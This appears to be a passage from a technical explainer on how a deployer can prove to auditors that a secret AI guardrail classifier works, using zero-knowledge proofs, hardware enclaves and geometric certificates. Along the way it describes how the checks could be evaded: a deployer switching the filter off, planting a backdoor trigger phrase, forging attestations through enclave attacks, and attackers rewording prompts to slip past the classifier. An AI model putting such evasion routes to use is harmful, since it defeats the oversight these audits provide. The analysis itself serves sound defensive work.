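The next round applies the same test to a single row, which blends the original two in proportions set by the auditor's X. Each round halves the table, so a table of a million numbers takes 20 rounds. At the end, the deployer's claim is about a single number, which the auditor checks against the commitment. The same method works for the sums of products that come from multiplying by a table of weights, but with curves in place of straight lines. In practice the software usually derives the "random" choices from a hash of the messages so far, so the deployer can produce the proof alone and anyone can check it later.

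Exponentials and similar functions are hard to express as sums and products, so the deployer and the auditor agree on a public table of their inputs and outputs, and the deployer proves that every pair it used appears in the table. In Liang and colleagues' protocol, the auditor recomputes the table itself, because a deployer who could choose the table could substitute a different function. The checks start from the final result and work backwards through the layers. Checking a layer's output leaves a claim about its input, which is the output of the layer before it. This continues until the only claims left are about the weights, which the commitment fixes, and the prompts, which the auditor already has.

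For models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, Liang and colleagues estimate that multiplying by the weights takes only 4 to 6 seconds of a total proving time of 41 to 59 seconds. More than half of the total is spent on softmax, a function that sets how much each token draws on the others. The number of pairs of tokens to compare grows with the square of the prompt's length, so long prompts take disproportionately long to prove.

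The proof doesn't cover every step. South and colleagues assume a public program that splits text into tokens, and their proof starts from the tokens. An auditor would have to run that program themselves and check that the deployer doesn't alter the text beforehand.

### Proving a live verdict

The audit result applies to the committed classifier, and customers want to know whether that classifier also screens their requests. A proof of inference against the same published commitment can show that it does. South and colleagues propose a "predict, then prove" arrangement, in which the deployer answers at once and delivers the proof seconds or minutes later. To save computing, the deployer could produce proofs only when somebody challenges an answer. Occasional challenges to randomly chosen answers would then give a statistical guarantee about the unchallenged ones.

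Random challenges provide only weak evidence that a guardrail was running. The proof shows which verdict the committed classifier gives on a prompt, but not that the deployer ran the classifier when the prompt arrived. A deployer could switch the filter off and run the classifier only on prompts that are later challenged. An auditor would catch this only if the classifier would have blocked a challenged prompt. In the earlier example of a million prompts a day, the classifier blocks 5,985, or about 0.6%, so an auditor would need about 500 random challenges for a 95% chance of noticing that the filter was off.

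The auditor would do much better by posing as a customer and sending harmful prompts. If the filter were off, all of them would get through, but the deployer could prove a "pass" verdict for only about one in a hundred. The deployer could also publish a commitment to the exact score with every reply. It would then have to run some classifier on every prompt, and a substitute that used less compute would rarely give exactly the same score as the audited one.

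Ordinary users can't be relied on to make these challenges. Someone whose harmful request got past the classifier has no reason to challenge it. South and colleagues also note that either the challenger or the deployer has to pay for the proof.

### How long proving takes

In South and colleagues' tests, proving one run of a small image classifier with 19,800 weights took 3.1 seconds, while proving one run of nanoGPT, a language model with 250,000 weights, took 2,781 seconds, or about 46 minutes. Checking the nanoGPT proof took under three seconds, but producing it required a 219-gigabyte proving key, a file the deployer needs to make proofs. South and colleagues found memory to be the main limit on model size. The number of weights is a poor guide to proving time. An image generator with four times as many weights as nanoGPT took 142 seconds, partly because it performs a quarter as many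 operations.

Later systems are much faster. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports speeds nearly 279 and 185 times those of two earlier systems. *ZKTorch* (Chen, Tang and Kang, 2025), which presents a tool that handles many kinds of model, reports proving up to six times faster than an earlier general-purpose tool. These multiples can't be combined because each has a different baseline.

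The systems also differ in how much of a model's computation they prove. In *DeepProve*, Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026) describe zkGPT as a partial implementation for a single token. Their own system, built largely at the company Lagrange Labs, proves all the tokens in a reply. A language model writes one token at a time, but given the finished text it can recompute every choice in a single run, so the proof only has to cover that run. This would help with guardrails that write out their reasoning, but a plain classifier already needs only one run.

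*NANOZK* proves each layer of a model separately, so that many machines can share the work. Its summary reports 43 seconds for "GPT-2 scale" models, with a proof of 6.9 kilobytes. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, an August 2026 review of published figures, the paper's measurements show about 43 seconds, including setup, for one component of a layer. The largest complete layer the researchers measured had a width of 128, and their figure of 68 seconds for a layer of width 768 is a projection. They also offer an option that requires less computation because it proves only the most influential layers. This may be enough to catch accidents, but a dishonest deployer could alter the computation in the unproved layers.

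The figures that Liang and colleagues published in October 2026 look the most useful for an audit, but they are totals of separate measurements and estimates, not timings of a complete proof. The researchers timed the main operations separately on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor, using made-up numbers of the right dimensions, and estimated some costs from the measured trend. For one sequence of 512 tokens, the total was 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Committing to the weights of the smaller models takes another two to three and a half minutes, but only once per model. The researchers also saw slowdowns of up to 70 times when other users shared the processor.

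Polyhedra Network's announcement, *zkPyTorch*, reports a proving time of about 150 seconds per token for Llama-3, a model with 8 billion weights, on a single processor thread. noze traces this figure to a preprint that describes no experimental setup and had not appeared in a peer-reviewed venue. The company has also given two different times for a well-known image classifier, 6.3 seconds in the same announcement and 2.2 seconds elsewhere.

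The last column of the table applies these figures to the running example, with 13,000 prompts of 200 tokens each.

| Source | Model | Reported cost | Conditions | Time for the example audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | nanoGPT, 250,000 weights | 2,781 s per run | Proving key of 219 GB | 14 months |
| Gailly and colleagues | GPT-2 | 174 tokens per minute | Full replies, work not distributed | 10 days |
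| Gailly and colleagues | Gemma 3 | 86 tokens per minute | Full replies, work not distributed | 21 days |
| Liang and colleagues | 1.1–1.5 billion weights | 41–59 s per 512 tokens | Sum of separate operations, one A100 | 6–9 days |
| Liang and colleagues | 13 billion weights | 131 s per 512 tokens | Sum of separate operations, one A100 | 20 days |
| Polyhedra Network | Llama-3, 8 billion weights | 150 s per token | One core, setup not described | 12 years |

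The 12 years are years of work for a single processor core (13,000 × 200 × 150 seconds is 390 million seconds). The estimate assumes that proving a token takes as long in a long prompt as in a short one, and as long for a token the model reads as for one it writes. Neither assumption is certain, especially since Polyhedra Network proves all the tokens of a text together, so they share some of the work. The estimate also leaves out the final proof of the totals. But the prompts are independent, so 1,000 cores could finish in about four and a half days if each had enough memory. Gailly and colleagues report 1,855 tokens per minute when several machines share the work, which would cut the audit to about a day.

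Attestable, an Israeli start-up founded in 2025 by three mathematicians, claims a mathematical breakthrough that makes zero-knowledge proofs practical for AI, according to CTech's *RAND, 8200, StarkWare and SSI alumni raise $20 million to secure AI*. noze quotes the company's technical post, which reports 53 tokens per second for Google's Gemma 4 31B on a single H100 graphics processor, and 77 with four shorter texts at once. Attestable calls these "alpha results". Its post doesn't give the total proving time, the memory requirement or the name of the proof system, so 53 tokens per second may not be the speed of proving. The claim is also unreplicated, since outsiders had no means of rerunning the tests as of 12 August, and Attestable has a product to sell. If the figure is a proving speed, the example audit would take about 14 hours on one processor.

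A wait of several days is tolerable for an audit, and a small classifier would take less time. For a model with 125 million weights, Liang and colleagues estimate 15.7 seconds per sequence, or about two and a half days for the audit set. Na's plain classifier, with 395 million weights, would probably take between that and a week. A probe could take longer despite its small size, because its proof has to cover part of the main model.

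Proving every live verdict would take far more computation than proving a test score. At 15.7 seconds per proof, a million requests a day would occupy about 180 graphics processors around the clock, and a classifier with over a billion weights would need roughly 475 to 680. Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* that zero-knowledge proofs for language models are thousands of times slower than running the model. Their own method takes less computation but assumes public weights, so it can't be used for a secret classifier.

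*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) cuts proving time from minutes to milliseconds by checking only a sample of the computation. The deployer commits to all the intermediate results of a run, then opens a few of them along randomly chosen paths from the output back to the input. One check may miss cheating, but repeated checks make detection more likely. The method could suit live traffic, but the checker sees the opened values, which a deployer might not accept if the classifier must stay secret.

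### The model proved and the model served

Classifiers normally calculate with decimal fractions, but most proof systems work with whole numbers. The deployer therefore first multiplies each weight by a fixed scale and rounds the result, which is a form of quantisation. At a scale of 100, a weight of 0.7368 becomes 74. Liang and colleagues prove their results for a rounded copy of the model. If the deployer serves the original model, the proved score belongs to a slightly different classifier than the one customers use.

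Polyhedra Network reports that the outputs of its rounded Llama-3 have a cosine similarity of 99.32% to the original's, where 100% would mean they point in the same direction. This figure doesn't measure how many verdicts change. Suppose a harmful prompt has a total of z = 0.01, for a score of 0.5025, and rounding lowers the total by 0.02. The score falls to 0.4975, and a blocked prompt becomes a miss. Most prompts are far from the threshold, so the proved count of 30 might be off by only a few. Attackers who keep rewording a prompt until it just gets through would find such cases more often.

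For live challenges, South and colleagues accept an answer if the proved output matches the served one within a margin of error. Pal and colleagues measured how far various changes shift a model's raw outputs. Even an unchanged model's outputs vary slightly from run to run, because graphics processors don't always add numbers in the same order. Rounding to 8 bits shifted the outputs of two small models at least 800 times as far as this noise, and more than seven times as far as one extra training step did. A margin wide enough for that rounding could therefore also accept answers from a classifier that the deployer had retrained slightly after the audit. Finer rounding would allow a narrower margin, but it would generally require larger tables and more work to prove.

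*OpenLLM* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) still lists loss of precision among the main difficulties in proving language models. Attestable says it proves the non-linear operations in ordinary floating-point arithmetic and rounds only the matrix multiplications, which would reduce the mismatch but not remove it.

The simplest remedy is to serve the rounded copy. The audit score then reflects any accuracy lost to rounding, and the deployer can prove live verdicts without a margin. A deployer that prefers to serve the original could report how often the two versions disagree on the audit set, but the auditor would have to trust the deployer about the original's verdicts.

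## Can trusted hardware do the same more cheaply?

The deployer can run the classifier in a trusted execution environment (TEE) at nearly normal speed and obtain a signed attestation of the result. This takes far less computation than a zero-knowledge proof, but it requires trusting the companies that make and operate the hardware.

### How attestation works

Engineers often call a TEE an enclave. Jin and colleagues describe attestation in terms of a public program f, a public input x, a secret input s and a result r = f(x, s). When the fictional deployer screens a customer's prompt, x is the prompt, s is the classifier's weights and r is the verdict. The procedure typically runs as follows:

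1. The hardware loads f into the enclave and computes its hash, m. Changing a single line of f would change m.
2. Inside the enclave, f creates a public key and a matching secret key. The hardware signs a statement containing m and the public key.
3. The deployer checks this statement, uses the public key to encrypt the weights, and sends them in. Only the program in that enclave can decrypt them.
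4. The program runs the classifier on the prompt.
5. It computes a hash of the prompt and the verdict, d = Hash(x, r). The hardware signs m and d together with a key that its operator is not supposed to be able to extract.
6. The customer checks the signature against the vendor's published key, hashes the public copy of f to see whether it gives m, and hashes the prompt and the verdict to see whether they give d.

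The hardware signs whatever d the program supplies, so a program could submit the hash of a verdict the classifier never gave. The customer rules this out by checking m, because anyone can read the code of f and confirm that it hashes the real prompt and verdict.

Besides changing the guardrail's code, Jin and colleagues altered a random byte of the attestation in 100 trials and the agent's reply in another 100. Verification failed every time and took only about 5 milliseconds. These trials show that the checks work when the hardware does, but none attacked the hardware itself.

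### An audit that neither side can see into

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to test scores. The auditor encrypts its test program and audit set and loads them into an enclave, and the deployer does the same with the model. The test program runs there and releases a single aggregate result. The hardware signs that result together with hashes of the model, the test program and the audit set, and the enclave publishes the signed statement in a public log.

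This has the advantage that the deployer never sees the audit prompts, as it would have to for a zero-knowledge proof. The deployer therefore can't train the classifier on them afterwards, and the auditor can reuse the same secret audit set.

The deployer, in turn, faces the risk that the auditor's program might leak the weights. Limiting what can leave the enclave guards against this. In the running example, the result is two counts, one between 0 and 3,000 and the other between 0 and 10,000. There are about 30 million such pairs, so a malicious test program could leak at most 25 bits through them in each run, compared with the over 6 billion bits in a classifier with 395 million 16-bit weights.

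After the audit, a separate enclave serves the model to users. It fetches the audit statement from the log, hashes the model the deployer loads, and shuts down if the two hashes differ. Each reply comes with an attestation that links the model, the audit result, the prompt and the reply. If a reply reveals a fault the audit should have found, the user can take this attestation to a regulator.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Nitro Enclaves, a service from Amazon Web Services (AWS). They tested Llama-3.1-8B, a chat model from Meta, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering multiple-choice questions, news summaries and toxic conversations. The same procedure would work for a guardrail classifier. Memory was limited, so they rounded the model's weights to 4 bits. The rounded model answered 51.4% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for a 16-bit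 version on a graphics processor (GPU). They attribute the gap to the rounding and to a different limit on how much text the model could take in at once.

Their design includes an optional step in which an enclave does the rounding and signs a statement that the rounded copy came from the original. This doesn't establish that both versions give the same verdicts, so a deployer that audits the rounded copy and serves the original still has the mismatch that affects zero-knowledge proofs.

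The table gives the running costs that Schnabl and colleagues measured.

| Set-up | Price per hour | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | $0.38 | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| No enclave, 4 cores | $0.19 | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| No enclave, 8 cores | $0.38 | 3.54 | $3.01 |
| No enclave, GPU | $0.89 | 202 | $0.12 |

The enclave costs 2.2 times as much per token as the same number of cores without one. It runs only 10% slower, but it needs a machine that costs twice as much. By the figures in the table, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as a GPU. The paper's summary gives this ratio as 21.7, but that is the ratio for four cores without an enclave ($2.61 to $0.12). Most of the difference between the enclave and the GPU arises because Nitro Enclaves had no GPU to use, and has little to do with security.

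At 1.84 tokens per second, the example audit of 13,000 prompts with 200 tokens each would take about 16 days and cost $151. Liang and colleagues estimated that zero-knowledge proofs would take 6 to 20 days, but the proofs would need a data-centre GPU, while the enclave would need only four ordinary CPU cores. Schnabl and colleagues expected that a GPU enclave could reduce the overhead to about five times.

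### GPU enclaves today

More recent measurements suggest that even five times was far too pessimistic. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, rented one NVIDIA H100 GPU and ran two language models on it with and without protection. Under a steady load, protection reduced tokens per second by 15% for the smaller model and 17% for the larger one. (The paper gives 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides the difference by the lower, protected rate.) Users waited 22% to 28% longer for the first token. With protection, the larger model also reached its maximum throughput at fewer simultaneous requests, so a company that planned its capacity from quiet periods could run short at busy times.

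*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found a smaller loss on the H100, 4% to 8%, which shrank as the GPU handled more text at once. It found that enclaves on ordinary processors lost under 10%, close to the slowdown in Schnabl and colleagues' prototype.

On NVIDIA's newer Blackwell GPUs, the results depend heavily on the software. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports a loss of 1% to 3% with well-configured software and 30% to 40% with standard software. The calculations run at full speed, but encrypting traffic causes a delay, especially for the commands that the main processor sends to the GPU. Each command took about 12 microseconds longer, so combining many small commands into one removes most of the delay. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports losses of 1% to 7.5%. Both sources have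 a commercial interest in the technology, since Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company, and NVIDIA makes the GPUs. But Wang and colleagues work for Mozilla, and even their figures are far below a factor of five.

Schnabl and colleagues noted that being restricted to a single GPU limited model size. NVIDIA now supports enclaves that span up to eight GPUs, which should be ample for a guardrail classifier and would hold many main models too. Fitting the main model matters if the classifier is a probe, because a probe's input comes from inside that model.

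In Wang and colleagues' test, the protected H100 processed 1,239 tokens per second when running a model with 7 billion weights. At that rate, the example audit would take about 35 minutes, compared with 30 minutes without protection. An auditor could repeat an audit this short after every update to the classifier.

These results all measure speed. Asad and Grunseid assume that the protection works and leave testing it to others, and Wang and colleagues ran their tests without Secure Boot, a standard safeguard against tampered start-up software.

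### Attesting to a guardrail on live traffic

Jin and colleagues use an enclave to prove that a guardrail screened a particular reply from an AI agent. Their public program contains the guardrail and a proxy that every message to or from the agent's language model must pass through. The developer then loads the agent as the secret input. A user can request proof in the chat and receives an attestation covering the program and the reply.

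| Task | Without enclave | With enclave | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 421 ms | 547 ms | 30% |
| Reply to the same prompts | 2,050 ms | 2,828 ms | 38% |
| Fact check with Loki | 15,964 ms | 20,408 ms | 28% |
| Reply to factual questions | 1,930 ms | 2,408 ms | 25% |

Jin and colleagues report a mean added latency of 34%, which matches the average of the two Llama Guard rows, but all four rows average 30%. Producing each attestation takes another 98 milliseconds. For the fictional deployer's million requests a day, that adds up to 27 hours of signing per day, so two enclaves could keep up, whereas zero-knowledge proofs would need about 180 GPUs.

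The enclave ran on a machine that cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the $0.0104 for a small machine that could have run the agent without protection. The difference is only about $1,600 a year. The enclave needs the more expensive machine because the whole program, including its operating system, has to fit in the enclave's memory.

These figures do not cover running a guardrail model inside an enclave, because the program sent each text to an outside service, which ran Llama Guard 3 and returned the verdict. The attestation therefore showed that the program had asked for a verdict, but users had to trust the service to run the right model. In the chat demonstration, the attestation also covered the reply but not the user's question, so a dishonest developer could present an attested reply to one question as the answer to another.

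Even when an attestation is sound, the guardrail may be poor. Jin and colleagues measured recall for each category of item, and precision, the share of items the guardrail put in a category that belonged there.

| Guardrail | Category | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Safe | 87% | 89% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Unsafe | 59% | 54% |
| Loki | Not factual | 71% | 81% |
| Loki | Factual | 74% | 61% |

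These errors are one reason Jin and colleagues warn that proof of execution is not proof of safety. Another is deliberate evasion, such as a financial news agent giving false advice with a valid proof attached. They recommend that users insist on guardrails that researchers have tested and consider best practice.

### When the guardrail is the secret

That remedy assumes a public guardrail. Jin and colleagues publish the guardrail and hide the agent, but the fictional deployer wants to hide the guardrail. Loading the classifier in place of the agent wouldn't work, because m covers only the public program and d covers only the prompt and the verdict. The deployer could load a classifier that passes every prompt, and all of the customer's checks would still succeed.

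The public program therefore has to hash the secret too. It can compute h, the hash of the weights and the threshold, then compute d = Hash(x, r, h) and publish h with each verdict. The deployer could not switch to another classifier without changing h, so a customer could confirm that the same classifier screened every prompt.

Like any commitment, though, h doesn't show how good the classifier is. Anyone who doubts Llama Guard 3 can download and test it, or read what others have found, but a customer who sees only h can do neither. The deployer therefore also needs an audit result tied to the same hash. An auditor's enclave would attest that the classifier with hash h missed 30 of 3,000 harmful prompts and blocked 50 of 10,000 harmless ones, and the live enclave would attest that the classifier with hash h passed this reply.

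Jin and colleagues preferred public guardrails partly because a developer can use one without commissioning an audit. A deployer with a secret classifier needs an audit, and a new one whenever h changes.

The public program also has to control the release of the main model's reply. It should hold the reply until the classifier has passed it, then release it with an attestation. The attestation would show that the filter ran before the reply went out, which a zero-knowledge proof of inference can't show.

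Mistakes in this program can undo the guarantee. Jin and colleagues point out that an agent able to run commands inside the enclave could bypass the guardrail without changing the measurement m. They suggest loading the agent only as text that the enclave cannot execute. A secret classifier is easier to contain because its weights are only numbers. Schnabl and colleagues likewise note that if the model's code is public and only the weights are secret, the enclave doesn't need to isolate the model from the rest of the program.

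A deployer could still train a secret classifier to pass any text containing a certain phrase. Unless the phrase appeared in the audit set, the audit would report the usual 30 misses. Researchers could look for such a backdoor in a public guardrail, though they might not find it.

### Whom the auditor has to trust

AWS designs the protection in Nitro Enclaves, runs the machines and holds the key that signs the attestations. This is acceptable if the deployer is an unrelated company. But Amazon also sells a guardrail, and if it used Nitro Enclaves to attest to that guardrail, customers would again have to rely on Amazon's word.

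A GPU enclave usually involves at least two vendors, Intel or AMD for the main processor and NVIDIA for the GPU. *PAL*M* (2026), a system for attesting to properties of large models, assumes that Intel's and NVIDIA's hardware works as described. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of NVIDIA's design, notes that the protected software on the main processor has full power to configure the GPU. A flaw in that software could therefore expose whatever the GPU is working on.

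The most serious known weakness is to physical attacks. Schnabl and colleagues relied on memory encryption to keep out attackers with access to the machine, but researchers have since defeated it on Intel and AMD server chips. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that these chips always encrypt the same data at the same memory address in the same way. In an attack called TEE.fail, a device between the memory and its slot records the encrypted traffic, and repeated patterns in it reveal secrets. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) relays an estimate that the attack takes three minutes, though the attacker also needs control of the operating system.

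The secrets at risk include the keys that sign attestations. An attacker with such a key can sign a statement about a program that never ran. TEE.fail used extracted keys to pass NVIDIA's attestation while running GPU work outside the protected area. A newer attack, DDRop, makes the memory ignore some updates, so the processor reads old data as if it were current. According to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*, the attack uses a device that costs under $200 and lets an attacker forge attestations on Intel's system, with more limited effects on AMD's.

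Vendors do not promise protection against any of this. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no remedy for TEE.fail because physical attacks are out of scope. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) also treats such attacks as out of scope. In an earlier notice, Intel recommended a stronger encryption mode against one related attack and advised anyone relying on an enclave to find out how well the machine's owner guards it.

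That advice matters more for a guardrail audit than for most uses of enclaves. A company that rents a protected server mainly fears outsiders, and *TEE Anchor* notes that guarded data centres make it hard for them to reach the memory. A deployer that owns its servers can physically open them, and it has a motive to forge a good test score. An auditor should insist on a machine that the deployer doesn't control. Intel notes that a machine's owner can identify itself during attestation, so the auditor can check this.

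Moving the classifier to someone else's machine stops the deployer from cheating, but whoever controls that machine could use the same attacks to steal the weights. A zero-knowledge proof avoids both problems, since the weights never leave the deployer and the proof doesn't depend on who owns the computer. That may justify several days of computation for an occasional audit of a valuable classifier, but of the two options, only enclaves are affordable for a million verdicts a day.

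Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several vendors' hardware. Suppose that each of two systems independently has a 5% chance of being broken. If the auditor accepts only results on which both agree, a forger has to break both, and the chance that both can be broken is 0.25%. But a thief can steal the classifier by breaking either one, so using two systems raises the chance that theft is possible from 5% to 9.75%. Independence is also doubtful, because DDRop affects both Intel's and AMD's systems.

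Some attacks need no physical access. TDXRay lets the software that manages a server watch which parts of memory an enclave uses. Researchers have used it to recover users' prompts while a language model's software was splitting them into tokens. A deployer that managed the server could use it to read the auditor's secret prompts, which the auditor could then no longer safely reuse. AMD classes such techniques as out of scope too in its document *TDXRay*, and leaves it to developers to write programs whose memory use doesn't depend on secret data.

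Other attacks break protections that the vendors do promise. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes a flaw, disclosed in April 2026, that let a malicious cloud company forge attestations on AMD servers using software alone. The attack worked every time. AMD has issued updates, so a verifier now has to check that the server has them. AMD had known of the flaw since August 2025, and an attestation from an unpatched server between then and the disclosure is weak evidence, even if the auditor checked its signature.

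The connection to the enclave can also be a weak point. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying an attestation to an encrypted connection, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*. None of them stopped an attacker from showing a client the attestation of a genuine enclave while diverting the connection to a compromised machine. A deployer attacked this way would check a valid attestation and then send its weights to the attacker.

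## Can a deployer prove that a whole class of harmful inputs is blocked?

A proved test score covers only the prompts in the audit set. A deployer might want to prove something broader, for example that its classifier blocks every request for help with a nerve agent, however the user words it. Such a proof would need an exact definition of the class of harmful inputs, and nobody has one for text.

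Researchers who verify image classifiers can define a class of inputs by distance. They might take a photograph of a stop sign, let every pixel change by up to 1%, and prove that the classifier gives the same answer for all the resulting images. The class makes sense because a stop sign is still a stop sign after slight changes in brightness. A useful distance is harder to define for text. Replacing "prevent" with "cause" in "How do I prevent an explosion?" reverses the meaning, while two requests for the same recipe may have hardly a word in common. Kezins and colleagues describe finding a usable measure of distance for text as an open problem.

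Existing verification methods also work poorly on transformers, the networks behind nearly all language models. These methods track the range of values each layer can produce, and their approximation errors accumulate from layer to layer until the ranges are too wide to prove anything useful.

### A box in the last layer

Kezins and colleagues avoid both problems by defining the class inside the classifier. They run known harmful prompts through the network, record the vector x that reaches the last layer for each one, and draw a box around these vectors. They then ask whether the classifier would block every vector in the box. Since similar texts tend to have nearby vectors, the box may also contain the vectors of harmful prompts that nobody has collected.

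A higher total z = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b always gives a higher score σ(z), so the lowest score in the box is at the point with the lowest total. Inside a box, each number xᵢ can take any value from lᵢ to uᵢ regardless of the others, which means that each term can be minimised separately. If wᵢ is positive, the term wᵢxᵢ is smallest at lᵢ, and if wᵢ is negative, it is smallest at uᵢ. The lowest total is therefore

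z_min = Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b,

and the classifier blocks the whole box exactly when σ(z_min) > τ.

For a classifier with w = (2, −1) and b = 0.5, and a box with x₁ between 0.5 and 1.5 and x₂ between −1 and 0.5, the smallest value of 2x₁ is 1 and the smallest value of −x₂ is −0.5. So z_min = 1 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and the lowest score is σ(1), about 0.73, at the corner (0.5, 0.5). The box passes at a threshold of 0.7 and fails at 0.8.

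This calculation is exact and takes one step per coordinate. When a box fails, the corner is a point that the classifier would let through, but it may be far from any real prompt. Suppose the deployer drew this box around two harmful prompts with vectors (0.5, −1) and (1.5, 0.5). Their totals are 2.5 and 3 and their scores are 0.92 and 0.95, so the classifier blocks both at a threshold of 0.8. The box still fails because the classifier would let through a corner where there is no prompt.

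To reduce this empty space, Kezins and colleagues rotate the box so that its sides follow the directions in which the vectors vary most. They rotate the weights in the same way, which leaves every total unchanged. In the example, the rotated box shrinks to the line between the two prompts. The lowest score on that line is 0.92, so the box passes at a threshold of 0.8.

### Why every box failed

Kezins and colleagues trained their three classifiers from the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and built the boxes from 10,000 harmful records in ToxiGen, a machine-generated collection of hate speech. For each classifier, they tried a single box and several smaller boxes around clusters of similar records.

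They used two thresholds. One gave the best balance between misses and false alarms, and the other was low enough to catch all 100 harmful records in a small test. For Llama the two were the same. Every configuration of boxes failed at both thresholds.

| Classifier | Threshold | Caught (of 100 harmful) | False alarms (of 100 harmless) | Lowest score among the 10,000 | Share of fitted distribution above threshold |
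|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.48 | 86 | 6 | 0.070 | 55% |
| BERT | 0.13 | 100 | 59 | 0.070 | 100% |
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 85 | 25 | 0.002 | 90% |
| GPT-2 | 0.15 | 100 | 83 | 0.002 | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 100 | 3 | 0.003 | 80% |

The failures are less informative than they sound. A box that contains a prompt the classifier misses must fail, because that prompt is itself a point below the threshold. The fifth column shows that each classifier missed at least one of the 10,000 records at both thresholds, so a single box around all the records was certain to fail, and this could be known without computing a corner.

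The smaller boxes could in principle have done better, since the clustering method leaves out isolated records. But Kezins and colleagues give only one verdict for each set of boxes, so it is unclear how many boxes failed, or whether the failures came from real prompts or from corners of the boxes that contain no prompts.

They take the missed records as confirmation that the holes are real. That is fair, but an ordinary test would have found the same records by running the classifier on them. Some of the labels are also debatable. In one of the two missed records they print, the prompt is a string of sexist remarks and the reply is about news articles from the Philadelphia area. A deployer whose filter scores whole exchanges might reasonably let that through.

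### What a passing box would add

If a classifier did block all 10,000 records, it would also block every point between their vectors. This is because the last layer only multiplies and adds, so the total at any point between two vectors lies between their two totals. Halfway between the two prompts in the example, at (1, −0.25), the total is 2.75. A deployer that proves a perfect test score has therefore already certified this whole region, without drawing a box.

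The box adds only the region that extends beyond the prompts, and how far it extends depends on the choice of axes. A deployer who can choose the axes could align one with the weights w. The lowest total in the box would then equal the lowest total of any prompt in the set, so the box would pass whenever the test score was perfect. An auditor who wants stronger evidence than a perfect test score has to specify in advance how the axes will be chosen.

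The extra parts are useful if new harmful prompts fall inside them. To test this, Kezins and colleagues built boxes from 9,900 of the harmful records and counted how many of the other 100 fell inside. GPT-2's single box contained 83% of them, but also roughly half of 100 harmless records. If that box had passed, the classifier would have had to block those harmless records too. Llama's box contained only 23% of the new harmful records, so even a valid certificate would not have covered the rest.

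Kezins and colleagues attribute Llama's low figure to how widely the larger model spreads its representations of harm. But much of the gap may arise simply because Llama's vectors have more coordinates. The chance that a new record falls outside the range of 9,900 earlier ones in a given direction is about 2 in 9,901. If the coordinates were independent, about 86% of new records would fall inside the box for the smallest GPT-2, whose vectors have 768 coordinates, and about 44% for Llama, whose vectors have 4,096. Splitting the records into smaller boxes raised Llama's figure only to 28%.

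The certificate also covers only the last layer. It guarantees that the classifier blocks any text whose vector lands in the box, but not that a reworded version of a harmful prompt will land there. Attackers can exploit the earlier layers, which the certificate doesn't cover, by looking for wordings that those layers represent differently.

A failed box also doesn't give an attacker a prompt to use. Kezins and colleagues call it "fundamentally impossible" to turn a point in the last layer back into text. This seems too strong, since someone with the weights could search for texts whose vectors come close to the point. But such a text may not exist, and the calculation can't show whether one does.

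A box built from toxic remarks guarantees nothing about other harms. The records contained nothing on weapons, privacy violations or self-harm, so Kezins and colleagues say these categories receive no certificate.

### Percentages instead of guarantees

Because the boxes failed, the percentages in the table's last column are the more quotable results. Kezins and colleagues got them by replacing the box with a probability distribution. They fitted one or more multidimensional bell curves to the 10,000 vectors and calculated how much of the fitted distribution the classifier would block.

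A bell curve with centre μ and spread Σ (a table of how the coordinates vary, separately and together) gives totals that also follow a bell curve, with mean m = wᵀμ + b and variance s² = wᵀΣw. The share above the threshold is

1 − Φ((ln(τ/(1 − τ)) − m) / s),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. If there are several curves, the result is their weighted average.

For the small classifier above, suppose the curve is centred at (1, −0.25) and the two coordinates are independent, each with a variance of 0.25. Then m = 2.75 and s² = 4 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.25. A threshold of 0.8 corresponds to a total of 1.39, which is 1.22 standard deviations below the mean, so about 89% of the distribution lies above it.

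This figure depends on the shape of the fitted curve and may not match the share of prompts that the classifier catches. In the table, for example, BERT gets 100% at a threshold of 0.13, although one of the records used to fit the curve scored 0.070.

The percentage can also be far below the share of harmful records caught in the test. At its higher threshold, BERT's percentage is 55%, but it caught 86 of the 100 harmful records, which would be practically impossible if its true rate were 55%. Llama's percentage is 80%, but it caught all 100, which would happen about twice in ten billion tests if its true rate were 80%. Either the curves describe the scores badly or the 100 records are unlike the 10,000. GPT-2 had the highest percentage of the three at the balanced thresholds but caught the fewest records.

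Llama's 80% could also be too high or too low because Kezins and colleagues ignored how coordinates vary together within each curve. With 4,096 coordinates, 10,000 records are too few to estimate this for every pair. In the small example, if x₁ and x₂ tended to rise together, with a covariance of 0.2, the share above the threshold would be 98% instead of 89%. With a covariance of −0.2, it would be 83%.

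Even an accurate percentage would describe only typical harmful prompts, and an attacker only needs to find prompts in the remaining 10% or 20%.

### Proving bounds for a hidden network

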